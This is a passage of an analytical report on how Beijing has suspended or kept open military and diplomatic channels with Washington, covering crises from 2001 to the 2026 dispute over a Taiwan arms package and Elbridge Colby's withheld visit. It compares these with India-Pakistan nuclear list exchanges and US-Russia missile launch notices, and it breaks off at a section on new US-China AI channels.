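The lack of authority best explains the first hours after the 2001 collision. A few Chinese officials answered the US embassy's calls that day, but they had no information to give. Beijing published its first statement at about the time of its first meeting with the US ambassador, so it had probably settled its position before it heard from him. If Beijing had been withholding contact as punishment, it would have had little reason to receive him that evening. Chinese leaders went on avoiding calls for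 days afterwards, though they accepted letters. They had a position by then, so the more likely reason is that they were concerned about looking weak, at home or to Washington.

Beijing's August 2022 list of suspended talks was a signal. By 5 August the leadership had plainly made up its mind, and it published its decision in numbered items. Distrust of guardrails might explain why the list included the MMCA meetings, but not why it included talks on climate and narcotics, which do nothing to make American patrols safer. Public pressure is also a poor explanation, because the list included calls between theatre commanders that Beijing had never mentioned in public, so Chinese citizens could not have been demanding an end to them. Some may still have welcomed the announcement.

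The refusals of 2023 were different because Beijing had months to authorise a meeting between the defence ministers and kept declining. Sun notes that its ambassador, Xie Feng, still met US defence officials at the Pentagon that July. Beijing was therefore letting some officials discuss defence with Americans while withholding its generals. It may have been protesting or trying to keep the US military guessing, but outsiders cannot easily tell which because both would lead to the same refusal.

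If Beijing suspends talks because it loses little by doing so, the hardest cases to explain are the arms sales after which it suspended none. Beijing probably found other ways to object, such as sanctioning manufacturers and holding drills around Taiwan. A textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, which Johnston summarises, ranks eight ways of signalling that China might use force, from public statements up to limited attacks, and puts publicised exercises third. By 2025 Beijing could send a stronger message than it would by suspending talks.

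Beijing may also have come to value the talks more. Since 2017 it has called military ties a "stabilising factor" in the relationship, and the International Crisis Group thought this view could make it less inclined to suspend them in protest. The presidents' three meetings in 2026 may have given it another reason not to disrupt contacts in response to the December sale. No Chinese official has confirmed either motive.

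### Do other governments do the same?

The United States has also broken off talks. After Tiananmen, it halted modest exchanges on doctrine and training until 1993, a longer break than any Chinese suspension since.

In 2018 both governments cut back military contacts in response to disputes. In May the Pentagon withdrew the PLA's invitation to the RIMPAC naval exercise over China's military build-up in the South China Sea. In September the US imposed sanctions over China's purchase of Russian weapons, and Beijing's response included postponing a meeting of the two countries' joint staffs.

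That postponed meeting mattered because the two militaries had set up the joint staff talks in 2017 so that senior officers could speak directly and limit a crisis. The two sides held the talks that November and had not held them again by May 2022. Beijing also pulled out of the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, a yearly meeting of foreign and defence chiefs, by declining to make a senior officer available to meet Defense Secretary Jim Mattis in October 2018.

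The Trump administration did not much value such meetings either. In 2017 it split the main US-China dialogue into four parts, and by November it had effectively ended the economic one. Haenle writes that it abandoned the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue in 2019. Contacts between the two militaries fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year during Trump's first term. The International Crisis Group found that interest in dialogue had faded, particularly in Washington, where critics thought Chinese officials only repeated prepared statements.

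Disputes over protocol have also kept the two sides from talking. In 2021 Washington wanted Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, because Xu outranked the defence minister and belonged to the chain of command. Beijing had offered the minister, Wei Fenghe, and took the American request as a slight. Austin had no contact with any Chinese counterpart until April 2022, though Chinese obstruction was only part of the reason.

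Washington also showed displeasure by withholding a senior visit in February 2023, when it postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip because of the Chinese balloon. But it still wanted the emergency line to work. Recorded American suspensions have mostly affected visits, exercises and regular dialogues. Beijing has withheld those too, and has also refused or ignored calls during a crisis.

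That difference may be partly due to circumstances. In most of these crises, the United States needed to reach Beijing because China was holding an American crew or because Washington wanted to explain an act that had angered Beijing. American officials have rarely received urgent Chinese calls that they could have refused. In autumn 2020, when Chinese officials were alarmed, American officials were willing to talk.

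## What has Beijing gained by withholding talks, and at what cost?

Withholding talks works as leverage if Washington drops, delays or scales back an act that Beijing opposes, or gives something to get the talks back. Washington must do so at least partly because of the suspension, which is usually harder to show. A suspension may register a protest or please the Chinese public without changing what the United States does.

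### Results of the earlier suspensions

By this test Beijing got little from the early cases. Lee Teng-hui still travelled to Cornell in 1995 after Beijing began postponing talks, and in 2022 Beijing cut talks only after Pelosi had left Taipei. In 1999 Washington apologised and paid compensation, but it had started apologising within a day of the bombing and would probably have paid anyway. Beijing obtained a letter of regret in 2001, but it was holding 24 Americans, who mattered far more to George W. Bush than Beijing's failure to answer calls. Bush did not meet Jiang Zemin's demand to stop the surveillance flights.

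Beijing also demanded an end to arms sales in 2008 and 2010. The sales continued, though Beijing may have delayed some of them. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (November 2026), Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk count three earlier disruptions, in 2005–06, 2007–08 and 2011–15, and say that American worries about losing Beijing's cooperation were often responsible. The longest disruption came after Beijing's broad suspension of 2010, so the fear of another may have made Barack Obama more cautious. But he had other reasons to want good relations with Beijing, and nobody has separated the effect of the military talks from the rest.

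Beijing's clearest gain was a concession unrelated to Taiwan. In November 2023, Washington lifted restrictions on a Chinese police institute to revive cooperation on drugs.

### Colby's visit and the $14 billion package

The 2026 case is different because the arms sale at stake has not gone ahead. In May 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under-secretary of defence for policy, had been discussing a summer visit to Beijing with Chinese officials, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official’s Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. People familiar with the talks told the newspaper that China had signalled it could not approve the visit until Donald Trump decided what to do about the arms package.

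| Date | The arms package | Colby's visit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Washington notifies Congress of an earlier sale worth $11.1 billion | Beijing cancels a round of negotiations about a visit in response |
| January 2026 | Congress informally clears a new package of about $14 billion | – |
| February | The administration puts off the formal notification after Beijing criticises the plan | – |
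| May | Trump meets Xi Jinping in Beijing and says he is holding the package "in abeyance" | Beijing makes approval wait for Trump's decision |
| June | Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the package is under review | – |
| August | No decision | Colby still has no invitation |
| September | Xi visits Washington; no decision | – |
| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; no decision | No visit reported |

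Beijing cancelled negotiations in December 2025 as a small reprisal for a sale, but it is not known to have stopped any standing talks afterwards. Counting the postponements of 2011 and the refused ministers' meeting of 2024, Beijing withheld something after four of the ten large packages since 2008, or five if the cancelled negotiations are included.

Neither government has confirmed that Beijing made the visit depend on the package. The Chinese embassy told the Financial Times that it was "not familiar" with the situation, and the Pentagon would not discuss possible travel. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Pentagon officials Beijing visit in doubt over 14 billion US arms package* (2026).

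In August Politico reported that Colby had been seeking an invitation for months and especially wanted to speak at the PLA's National Defense University. According to Sing Tao Daily's summary of the report, *傳國防部次長訪華計劃受阻* (2026), Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official who had recently been to Beijing, explained the delay by saying that Chinese officials were particularly unhappy about the December sale. He said they still planned to receive Colby at some point.

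Both explanations could be true, since Beijing could be angry about one sale while trying to prevent another. But they imply different things about leverage. If Beijing was punishing Washington for the December sale, it might invite Colby once enough time had passed, whatever happened to the new package.

Protocol may also have played a part. Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the *Global Times*, relayed in *中国拒绝美鹰派副防长访华？* (2026) ("China refuses a visit by a hawkish US defence official?") that no recent Pentagon policy chief had visited Beijing alone and that the PLA has no post that matches Colby's. He doubted that the story was true, and thought relations did not greatly need the visit. The two defence ministers had met in Malaysia in October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had gone to Beijing with Trump in May, and the military hotline was available.

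ABC News reported that the White House was still holding the package as of 19 November 2026. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

### Refusing talks before a decision

Beijing has usually suspended talks after Washington announces an arms sale to Taiwan. By then the US president has publicly committed himself, and withdrawing the sale would look like surrender. Suspending talks can punish him for that sale and perhaps make him hesitate over the next, but it has little chance of reversing the one he has announced.

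If Beijing withholds a visit before a sale, the president can comply by doing nothing. He does not have to cancel the sale or admit to a bargain, and he can give other reasons for waiting. Beijing does not have to announce anything and can deny that it set a condition, and it loses less face if the sale goes ahead. Withholding a visit beforehand should therefore be a better way to get a delay than cancelling meetings afterward, even if the visit matters no more than those meetings did.

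Pressure applied before a sale is notified is also harder to detect, because a count of notified packages leaves out any sale that Beijing prevented. Such a count can show that punishment seldom stops the next sale, but not whether earlier pressure prevented others. The number of prevented sales is unknown and could be zero.

Beijing's condition also had a weakness. According to the report, Beijing wanted Trump to decide, and each month without a decision delayed the visit further. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expected Beijing to use visits by Colby or Hegseth to get the package delayed, divided or downgraded. Dennis Wilder, the former CIA analyst, thought Beijing had a more modest aim. He told the Financial Times that the Chinese knew Trump would not end arms sales and wanted to spare Xi the embarrassment of an announcement before his September visit. If Wilder was right,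 Beijing achieved its aim.

### Why has Trump held the package?

The most direct evidence comes from Trump, who after the May summit called the weapons a "very good negotiating chip" and said he had discussed arms sales with Xi in detail. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity Missing the Strategy* (2026) says observers saw his earlier delay as an effort to keep that summit smooth. *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, says he held back approval to protect warm relations with Xi and a fragile trade truce.

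But a negotiating chip is meant to be traded, so Trump may have been holding the package to get something from Beijing. In August, observers told The Star (*US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal*, 2026) that he might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use it that way. The delay could come from Chinese pressure on Trump, Trump's pressure on China, or both. No public account names anything that Beijing has offered in exchange for the package.

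Administration officials point to weapons supplies instead. In May they said they were checking whether the US had enough weapons stockpiled for operations against Iran, eNCA reported. Rubio said in September that much of the question was how to balance the demands on American industry, and that the delay was not aimed at Taiwan, according to Newtalk's *川習會在即* (2026). The shortage is real, and *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, who said US forces were using some of the same missiles in the Iran war that Taiwan had bought and added, "I don't think this is a political issue".

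Kuo's argument explains slow deliveries better than it explains a missing notification. Washington can approve a sale years before it ships the weapons, and it has a backlog of almost $30 billion in approved orders for Taiwan. Taiwan received its first two new F-16s only in October 2026, more than seven years after the sale. Trump also approved the December 2025 package, which included rockets that are now scarce, although they may have been easier to supply then. A shortage of interceptors is also a weak reason to hold back the air defence radar and command system that the $14 billion package contains alongside Patriot missiles.

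The timing of the delay also fits diplomacy better than production. The administration first put off notifying Congress in February, after criticism from Beijing, and by September officials were considering dates based on when summits would take place. *140 億美元對台軍售將被延至年底處理？* (楊, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the announcement might wait until after the November and December meetings with Xi. One of the newspaper's sources said Trump had considered late 2028 or January 2029, when his term ends, until China hawks in Washington objected. Analysts quoted in *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) also expected the remaining summits to delay a decision.

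Rubio gave another explanation in June, when he told senators that "paused" was the wrong word and that the package was still going through the administration, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not 'paused'* (2026). The reason for the delay is still unclear, because a president could describe the package as under review whether he was yielding to Beijing, bargaining with it or waiting for missiles.

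Concern for relations with Beijing was therefore probably the main reason for the delay, and the munitions shortage a secondary one. But this is weak evidence that withholding Colby's visit worked. The delay began in February, months before Beijing reportedly tied the visit to the package. Xi could also threaten the trade truce or his own trip to Washington, and Trump had far more reason to care about those. Hegseth, Colby's superior, was sceptical of the visit, so losing it put little pressure on the Pentagon and probably less on Trump.

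What happens next might slightly clarify why Beijing set the condition. If Trump approves a smaller package and an invitation for Colby follows within weeks, a bargain becomes more likely. If he approves the full package and Beijing receives Colby anyway, the condition was probably a bluff or a protest over what happened in December.

### Would giving way bring more demands?

The case against waiting holds whether or not Colby's visit caused the delay, because it rests on what Beijing concludes from the delay. The German Marshall Fund article argues that Beijing already takes the hold as proof that it has a say in when the United States sells arms to Taiwan. If a delay follows each objection, Beijing has good reason to object earlier and ask for more.

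The argument also rests on the Six Assurances that Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan in 1982, one of which was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. No law requires presidents to keep the assurances. When reporters raised them in May, Trump said 1982 was "a long way" in the past, according to FPRI. A president who discusses a sale with Xi weakens the assurance on consultation even if he later approves the sale, because his successors will find it harder to refuse the same discussion.

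Some later events fit the warning. After its criticism in February, Beijing reportedly set a condition on Colby's visit, and in September Xi pressed Trump at the White House to say that he opposed Taiwan's independence, which Trump did not do. But Beijing also demanded an end to arms sales when Washington was giving it nothing, in years such as 2008 and 2010, so the new demands in 2026 are not evidence that concessions encouraged them.

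Defenders of the delay can point out that, in the meantime, the presidents met three times, the trade truce held, the militaries kept their scheduled meetings, and in September the two governments agreed on an AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan is also still going ahead. Newtalk, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported a senior US official as saying that Trump had approved more arms for Taiwan in his first term than any other president.

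This reply is fairly persuasive for a delay of weeks around a summit, but it weakens as the delay grows, because the leaders keep meeting and each new meeting is another reason to wait. The German Marshall Fund article also predicts that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be if it ends, because Beijing will have come to see it as settled. In that case Washington is postponing a crisis and possibly making it worse. Meanwhile, Taiwan's preparations slow and its political fight over defence spending sharpens, after its parliament spent months arguing over the $25 billion bill that is expected to fund the air defences.

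Glaser and Munk want the administration to start with a small part of the package. In October eNCA quoted a US official's recent remark that the chances of splitting it "have gone way up", although Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that month that he had heard nothing about separate batches. Officials in Taipei had earlier suggested that smaller sales might upset Beijing less, but since 2008 the size of a sale has been a poor guide to Beijing's response. In 2024 Beijing blamed a run of small sales when it halted arms control talks. Splitting the package would also give Beijing several occasions to retaliate instead of one.

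### What the refusals cost

In May 2023 a senior US defence official said that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen US requests for talks between senior leaders and nearly ten for working-level talks. These figures slightly overstate Beijing's responsibility for the lack of talks, because in 2021 Washington was itself insisting on a more senior counterpart than the Chinese defence minister.

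Colby's visit would have had some practical use. Glaser told the Financial Times that Colby could have raised China's nuclear build-up and its activity in space and cyberspace, and discussed crisis communications and the military uses of AI. He also meant to discuss a return visit by Hegseth. Lower-ranking officials covered crisis communications in November, so on that subject Washington mainly lost the chance to talk at a more senior level.

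Beijing also loses by withholding talks. It has passed up a chance to question Colby, one of the main officials behind US defence strategy, as his public views were softening. Hu notes that Colby told senators in 2025 that Taiwan was not an existential interest for the United States, and that in January 2026 he spoke of seeking stable relations and "a decent peace" with Beijing. When Beijing turns down an official who argues for contact, it helps those in Washington who say that contact is pointless. Encounters between ships and aircraft also endanger Chinese pilots and sailors, and the only person who died in the 2001 collision was Chinese. In autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack, they needed the reassurance that came over the Defense Telephone Link.

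Beijing lost little by withholding the visit in 2026 because, as Hu said, senior defence officials were meeting anyway. Washington could easily do without the visit for the same reason. To hurt Washington by refusing talks, Beijing has to give up contacts that it also uses.

### Did the gaps in talks raise the danger?

The Pentagon's 2023 report on China's forces recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of US aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. That was about one every four days, and more than in the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. In October 2023, according to US Indo-Pacific Command, a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber at night over the South China Sea.

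Beijing had cut off the MMCA's safety talks for more than half of those two years, but the Pentagon's count is weak evidence that this made the flying more dangerous. The count begins almost a year before Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022, and the two sides had held both the MMCA and the policy talks in 2021. The Pentagon gave one total for the whole period, so that figure can't show whether intercepts rose after the cancellation. The Pentagon also did not say how many flights the United States made, and more flights near China would produce more intercepts even if Chinese pilots behaved as before.

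Political hostility could also explain both the intercepts and the broken talks. US officials reported fewer risky intercepts in the months after Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, but the MMCA talks did not resume until the following April. If the decline began before then, the talks did not cause it, and Xi or his commanders probably told pilots to be more careful as relations recovered. The agreement to resume the talks may still have helped prompt those orders.

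No aircraft collided during the gap, but that is weak evidence that the gap was safe, because collisions are rare. The two militaries have had one fatal collision in about 25 years, and it happened while the MMCA was in force. If such collisions happen at random at that rate, there was about a 92 percent chance of having none in the 25 months before the theatre commanders spoke again. If the gap had tripled the risk, the chance would still have been about 78 percent.

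A missing channel would do more harm after a collision than before it. In 2001 the US ambassador waited ten to twelve hours for a meeting about 24 missing crew members, though no general suspension of talks was in force. In February 2023 Beijing refused the Pentagon's call about the balloon, but nobody had died and neither side was holding the other's crew. The two governments have not yet had to deal with a fatal accident during a long break in their military talks.

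## Which channels have stayed open through crises?

No crisis since 1995 has cut every link between Washington and Beijing. Both embassies have stayed open, and trade talks and written messages between leaders have usually continued. Beijing kept working-level military meetings going through most disputes over arms sales, but it suspended the main ones for well over a year after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

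### Embassies, trade talks and messages between leaders

Embassies have been the most dependable channel. Beijing withdrew its ambassador for some months in 1995, and in July 2020 each government closed one of the other's consulates, but the embassies kept working. In 1999 the Chinese ambassador met Bill Clinton within a week of the Belgrade bombing. In 2001 the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, negotiated the release of the 24 Americans held on Hainan. But an embassy depends on officials who are willing to receive its messages, as Prueher found on the first day of the Hainan crisis.

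Beijing left trade talks out of the suspensions it announced in 1999 and 2022. It wanted those talks to bring entry to the World Trade Organization in 1999 and an end to Donald Trump's tariffs in 2022. It may therefore protect trade talks only when it expects to gain from them.

In 2025 the dispute was about trade itself. Trump announced steep new tariffs on 2 April, and within ten days each government had put duties of more than 100 percent on the other's goods. Trade officials still agreed on a truce in Geneva on 12 May, less than six weeks after the announcement. By comparison, the shorter of Beijing's two broad suspensions of military talks over arms sales, in 2008, lasted nearly five months.

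Presidents have been slower to speak to each other than to write. Clinton's letter reached Jiang Zemin before their first call in 1999, and in 2001 George W. Bush and Jiang did not speak during the eleven-day Hainan crisis. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met three months after Pelosi's visit. After the tariffs of April 2025, Trump and Xi held their first confirmed call on 5 June.

A few small military tasks also continued during the early suspensions. PLA officers visited the United States to discuss air traffic control in May 1999, the two navies coordinated anti-piracy patrols in January 2009, and officials met in Beijing in April 2010 to discuss missing American servicemen. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to keep cooperating on the search for the remains of US soldiers in China, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). None of this work had much to do with Taiwan, and Beijing would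 gain little by stopping a search for war dead.

### Did the safety talks survive the tariff conflict of 2025?

The two militaries held a working group on safety under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025. Officers from the US Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and Coast Guard met officers from China's navy and air force (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2025). Reuters reported that it was the first working-level meeting between the two militaries in Trump's second term. China's defence ministry called the exchanges "candid and constructive" (Associated Press, *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*, 2025).

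The dates make this a weak test. Trump announced the tariffs on the afternoon of 2 April in Washington, when it was already early on 3 April in Shanghai. By then the officers had met for a day, and Beijing did not announce its retaliation until 4 April. Beijing had not cancelled the meeting over two smaller rounds of US tariffs in February and March, which is better evidence.

The MMCA working group meets only twice a year, and no session was due in the worst weeks of the conflict. The next one took place in Honolulu from 18 to 20 November, together with the yearly meeting, according to DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025). Trump and Xi had met in South Korea three weeks earlier. Reuters wrote that November that the two militaries were gradually restoring communications after several months of trade tensions, which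 suggests that other contacts had lapsed. There is no public record of Beijing cancelling a scheduled military meeting over tariffs, but few meetings were scheduled during that period.

### Military talks while Beijing withheld an invitation

In 2026, working-level talks continued while Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, waited for an invitation to Beijing. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) lists that year's three meetings, and the table also includes the policy talks of December 2025.

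| Date | Meeting | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 December 2025 | Defense Policy Coordination Talks, Washington | Washington notified Congress of the $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan on 17 December |
| 28–29 May 2026 | First MMCA working group of the year, Honolulu | A week earlier, the press had reported that Beijing was holding up Colby's visit |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, Washington | Trump had not decided on the $14 billion package, and Colby had made no reported visit |
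| 18–20 November 2026 | Second MMCA working group and yearly meeting, Shanghai | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November |

The December talks began two days before the notification of the record arms sale, according to the U.S. Department of War, so they cannot show that military dialogue survived the sale. The first scheduled military meeting on record after the sale is the MMCA working group of late May, more than five months later.

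That session was also later in the year than usual. The working group met in the first days of April in both previous years, on 3 and 4 April in 2024 according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). The announcement from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) gives no reason for the delay. Beijing may have quietly postponed the meeting because of the arms sale, or the two militaries may have wanted to wait until after Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. If the delay was a reprisal, it was too small to appear in any list of cancelled talks.

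The evidence from May onwards is much clearer. Officers from the two militaries met in Honolulu a week after the Financial Times reported the hold-up over Colby's visit. Both working groups met in November, while the package was still undecided. Beijing did much the same in 2010 and 2024, when it turned down US defence secretaries but kept up some lower-level meetings.

Beijing also kept talking to Colby. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, met him at the Pentagon on 23 July, Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. Around the end of August, General Yang Zhibin, who leads the PLA's Eastern Theater Command and so would direct operations around Taiwan, took a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada. The US military's Pacific command co-hosted the conference, and the delegation met American representatives there. Beijing was therefore willing to let a senior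 diplomat and a full general talk to Americans abroad while it withheld a visit to its capital.

That visit would have been a significant step up from earlier working-level meetings, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way* (2026). By November there were reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the head of US forces in the Pacific might soon go to China. When reporters asked about these reports, a Chinese defence spokesperson confirmed only the working group in Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

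Alvaro Smith, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, told guests at the Chinese embassy in July 2026 that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". He was praising his own department's work, but the record of meetings gives his claim some support.

Washington may also have made the meetings easier for Beijing to attend by describing them less accusingly. In April 2025, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said the MMCA talks were about reducing unsafe and unprofessional actions by the PLA. Its May 2026 announcement referred to unsafe and unprofessional "encounters" and did not blame either side.

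New agreements have been harder to get than further meetings. According to Newsroom America, officials at the November working group discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly. They did not announce signing the memorandum on crisis communication promised in September. In mid-November the Russian business magazine *Profil*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the memorandum.

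### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange each January

India and Pakistan have kept one exchange going through much worse crises. In an agreement of 31 December 1988, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to tell each other every 1 January which sites the agreement covers. The exchange requires no negotiation or meeting of experts. Pakistani officials give their list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad while Indian officials give theirs to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The handovers are simultaneous, so neither government has to go first.

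India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations on 1 January 2026 for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Husain's *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets* (2026) dates the first exchange to 1992, so the two governments have never missed a year. They exchanged lists in January 2000, a few months after fighting a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and in January 2002, when their armies faced each other along the border after an attack on India's parliament.

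India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called the conflict "an unusually severe military crisis" and judged that India had struck air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The two countries still made their next exchange of lists on schedule, less than eight months later.

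A treaty alone does not protect an arrangement between the two countries. In April 2025, shortly before the fighting, India suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the region's rivers between them. The suspension put pressure on Pakistan, which lies downstream. Withholding the nuclear list would have given India no such advantage and would have weakened a promise that also protects Indian sites. The two governments have also continued to exchange lists of each other's citizens in their prisons under a 2008 agreement. Geo News' *Pakistan and India exchange lists of prisoners* (2026) reported that they did so on 1 July 2026, with Pakistan giving details of 250 people.

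This record is a limited guide to crises because no list was due during the fighting of May 2025, so the exchange had to survive only months of bad relations. The unbroken run of exchanges also does not prove that the lists keep nuclear sites safe. General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that an Indian loitering munition, a weapon that circles in search of a target, may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility by accident. It had been searching for radars near the city of Sargodha, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). The two governments keep the lists secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan's list included the site.

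### The missile notices that Washington and Moscow kept

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Russia stopped some of their nuclear notices and continued others. New START, their 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, required each government to keep the other informed about its missiles, bombers and launchers. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023. According to SIPRI, the Russian foreign ministry said that day that Russia would observe the treaty's numerical limits and keep giving notice of missile launches.

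Washington responded in stages. In March 2023 it stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data. From 1 June it also withheld three other things, as Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reported:

- day-to-day notices about the status and location of weapons covered by the treaty;
- access for Russian inspectors to US bases;
- telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test.

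The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the U.S. steps "lawful countermeasures", close to the term Beijing uses when it suspends talks. But Washington continued to notify Moscow of launches of its long-range missiles and of major exercises. According to Inside Defense, it did so under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989, which neither government had suspended.

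New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The launch notices have continued. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that Washington had given notice of a Minuteman III test on 3 March, according to C4 Defence (2026). In May the Kremlin said it had notified Washington before testing its new Sarmat missile, Space War reported. Ryabkov's statement is the stronger evidence because he was confirming a notice that Russia had received, while the Kremlin was describing one it said it had sent.

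Washington withheld some routine notices and kept sending others, so being routine does not by itself explain which ones survived. The day-to-day notices it withheld were part of the treaty in dispute. Stopping them deprived Moscow of information about US forces but created little immediate danger. The launch notices it kept had a separate legal basis, and they help to prevent one side from mistaking a test for an attack. A government that stopped sending them would also risk being attacked by mistake.

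Senior talks have been much less durable than launch notices. Washington and Moscow suspended their high-level military dialogue in 2021 and agreed to restore it only in February 2026, hours after New START expired, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The launch notices continued throughout the suspension.

### Which features go with survival?

Six features help distinguish the channels that have stayed open from those that have not, though the evidence is much better for some features than for others.

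| Feature | What tends to survive | Main exception | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Military talks during trade disputes and most arms sales | The suspensions after the 2008 and 2010 arms sales | Moderate |
| Rank | Working-level meetings | The MMCA and the policy talks after August 2022 | Fairly strong in limited disputes, poor in broad ones |
| Routine exchange or negotiation | Fixed exchanges that need no bargaining | New START's day-to-day notices in 2023 | Strong for the other rivals, thin for China |
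| Benefit to Beijing | Talks from which Beijing wants something soon | The MMCA, which also protects Chinese crews | Moderate |
| Ministry in charge | Contacts through embassies and trade officials | Climate talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024 | Weak |
| Symbolic value to Washington | Meetings that bring US officials little prestige | Climate and narcotics talks aside, few cases allow a test | Weak |

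Beijing made its broadest cuts after events it regarded as attacks on China's sovereignty: Lee Teng-hui's trip to the United States in 1995, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The tariffs of 2025 did far more economic damage than any of these, but Beijing did not announce a suspension of military talks over them. The comparison is imperfect because no session under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) was due at the height of the tariff conflict.

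The most consistent pattern in the US–China record is that lower-ranking officials keep meeting when Beijing refuses or postpones senior contacts, as it did in 2010, 2011, 2024 and 2026. The pattern broke down after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In late 2022 the two defence ministers spoke while the lower-level MMCA talks were still suspended. Low rank seems to protect a meeting when Beijing wants to make a limited protest, but does little to protect it when Beijing cuts contacts across the board.

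**Routine exchange or negotiation.** A fixed exchange is harder to stop than a meeting. Two governments must agree on a date, a place and an agenda to meet, so either can stop the meeting by failing to reply. If an exchange is due on a known day, a government has to break a clear obligation to stop it. In July 2024 Beijing halted negotiations on nuclear arms while regular military meetings continued, which is consistent with this. But nearly all US–China channels are meetings or calls, and the best evidence comes from other countries.

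**Benefit to Beijing.** Beijing may keep open the channels that benefit it, but this explanation is circular if the only evidence that Beijing valued a channel is that it kept it. The trade talks offer earlier evidence, since Beijing was already seeking entry to the World Trade Organization before the 1999 bombing and relief from US tariffs before Pelosi's visit. The MMCA is evidence against the explanation, because Beijing closed it even though Chinese sailors and pilots benefit from safer encounters.

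**Ministry in charge.** China's diplomats have often been available when its generals were not. Its ambassador went to the Pentagon in July 2023 during the dispute over Li Shangfu, and Ma Zhaoxu met Colby there three years later. But five of the eight measures China took in August 2022 concerned civilian cooperation, and in 2024 the Foreign Ministry itself announced the end of the arms control talks. Beijing may suspend military channels more often simply because its complaints are so often about US military support for Taiwan.

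Beijing may choose which channels to cut by their symbolic value to Washington. It cut talks on climate and narcotics in 2022, when both were priorities for Biden, and it withheld visits that Gates and Colby openly wanted. But nobody has ranked the channels by their value to Washington before a crisis and then checked which ones Beijing cut. Visits by higher-ranking officials also carry more prestige, so most of these cases would look the same if Beijing cared only about rank.

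The features also overlap in India and Pakistan's lists, which are routine, involve only junior diplomats and protect both countries. There are too few cases to say how much each feature helps keep a channel open. The MMCA offers the clearest comparison, because its low level and its benefit to Chinese crews stayed the same throughout. It met during the disputes over arms sales in 2024 and 2026 but not for 20 months after Pelosi's visit, so in its case, at least, the trigger mattered more than the design of the channel.

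## What AI channels did the two governments have by December 2026?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI Dialogue and an AI incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. Both are too new to have been through a crisis. By early December neither government was known to have announced that the incident channel was working, and there was no public record of the Dialogue session due in November. Economic officials have led the talks so far, which keeps the talks separate from the military contacts that Beijing has cut most often.

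### One round of talks under Biden

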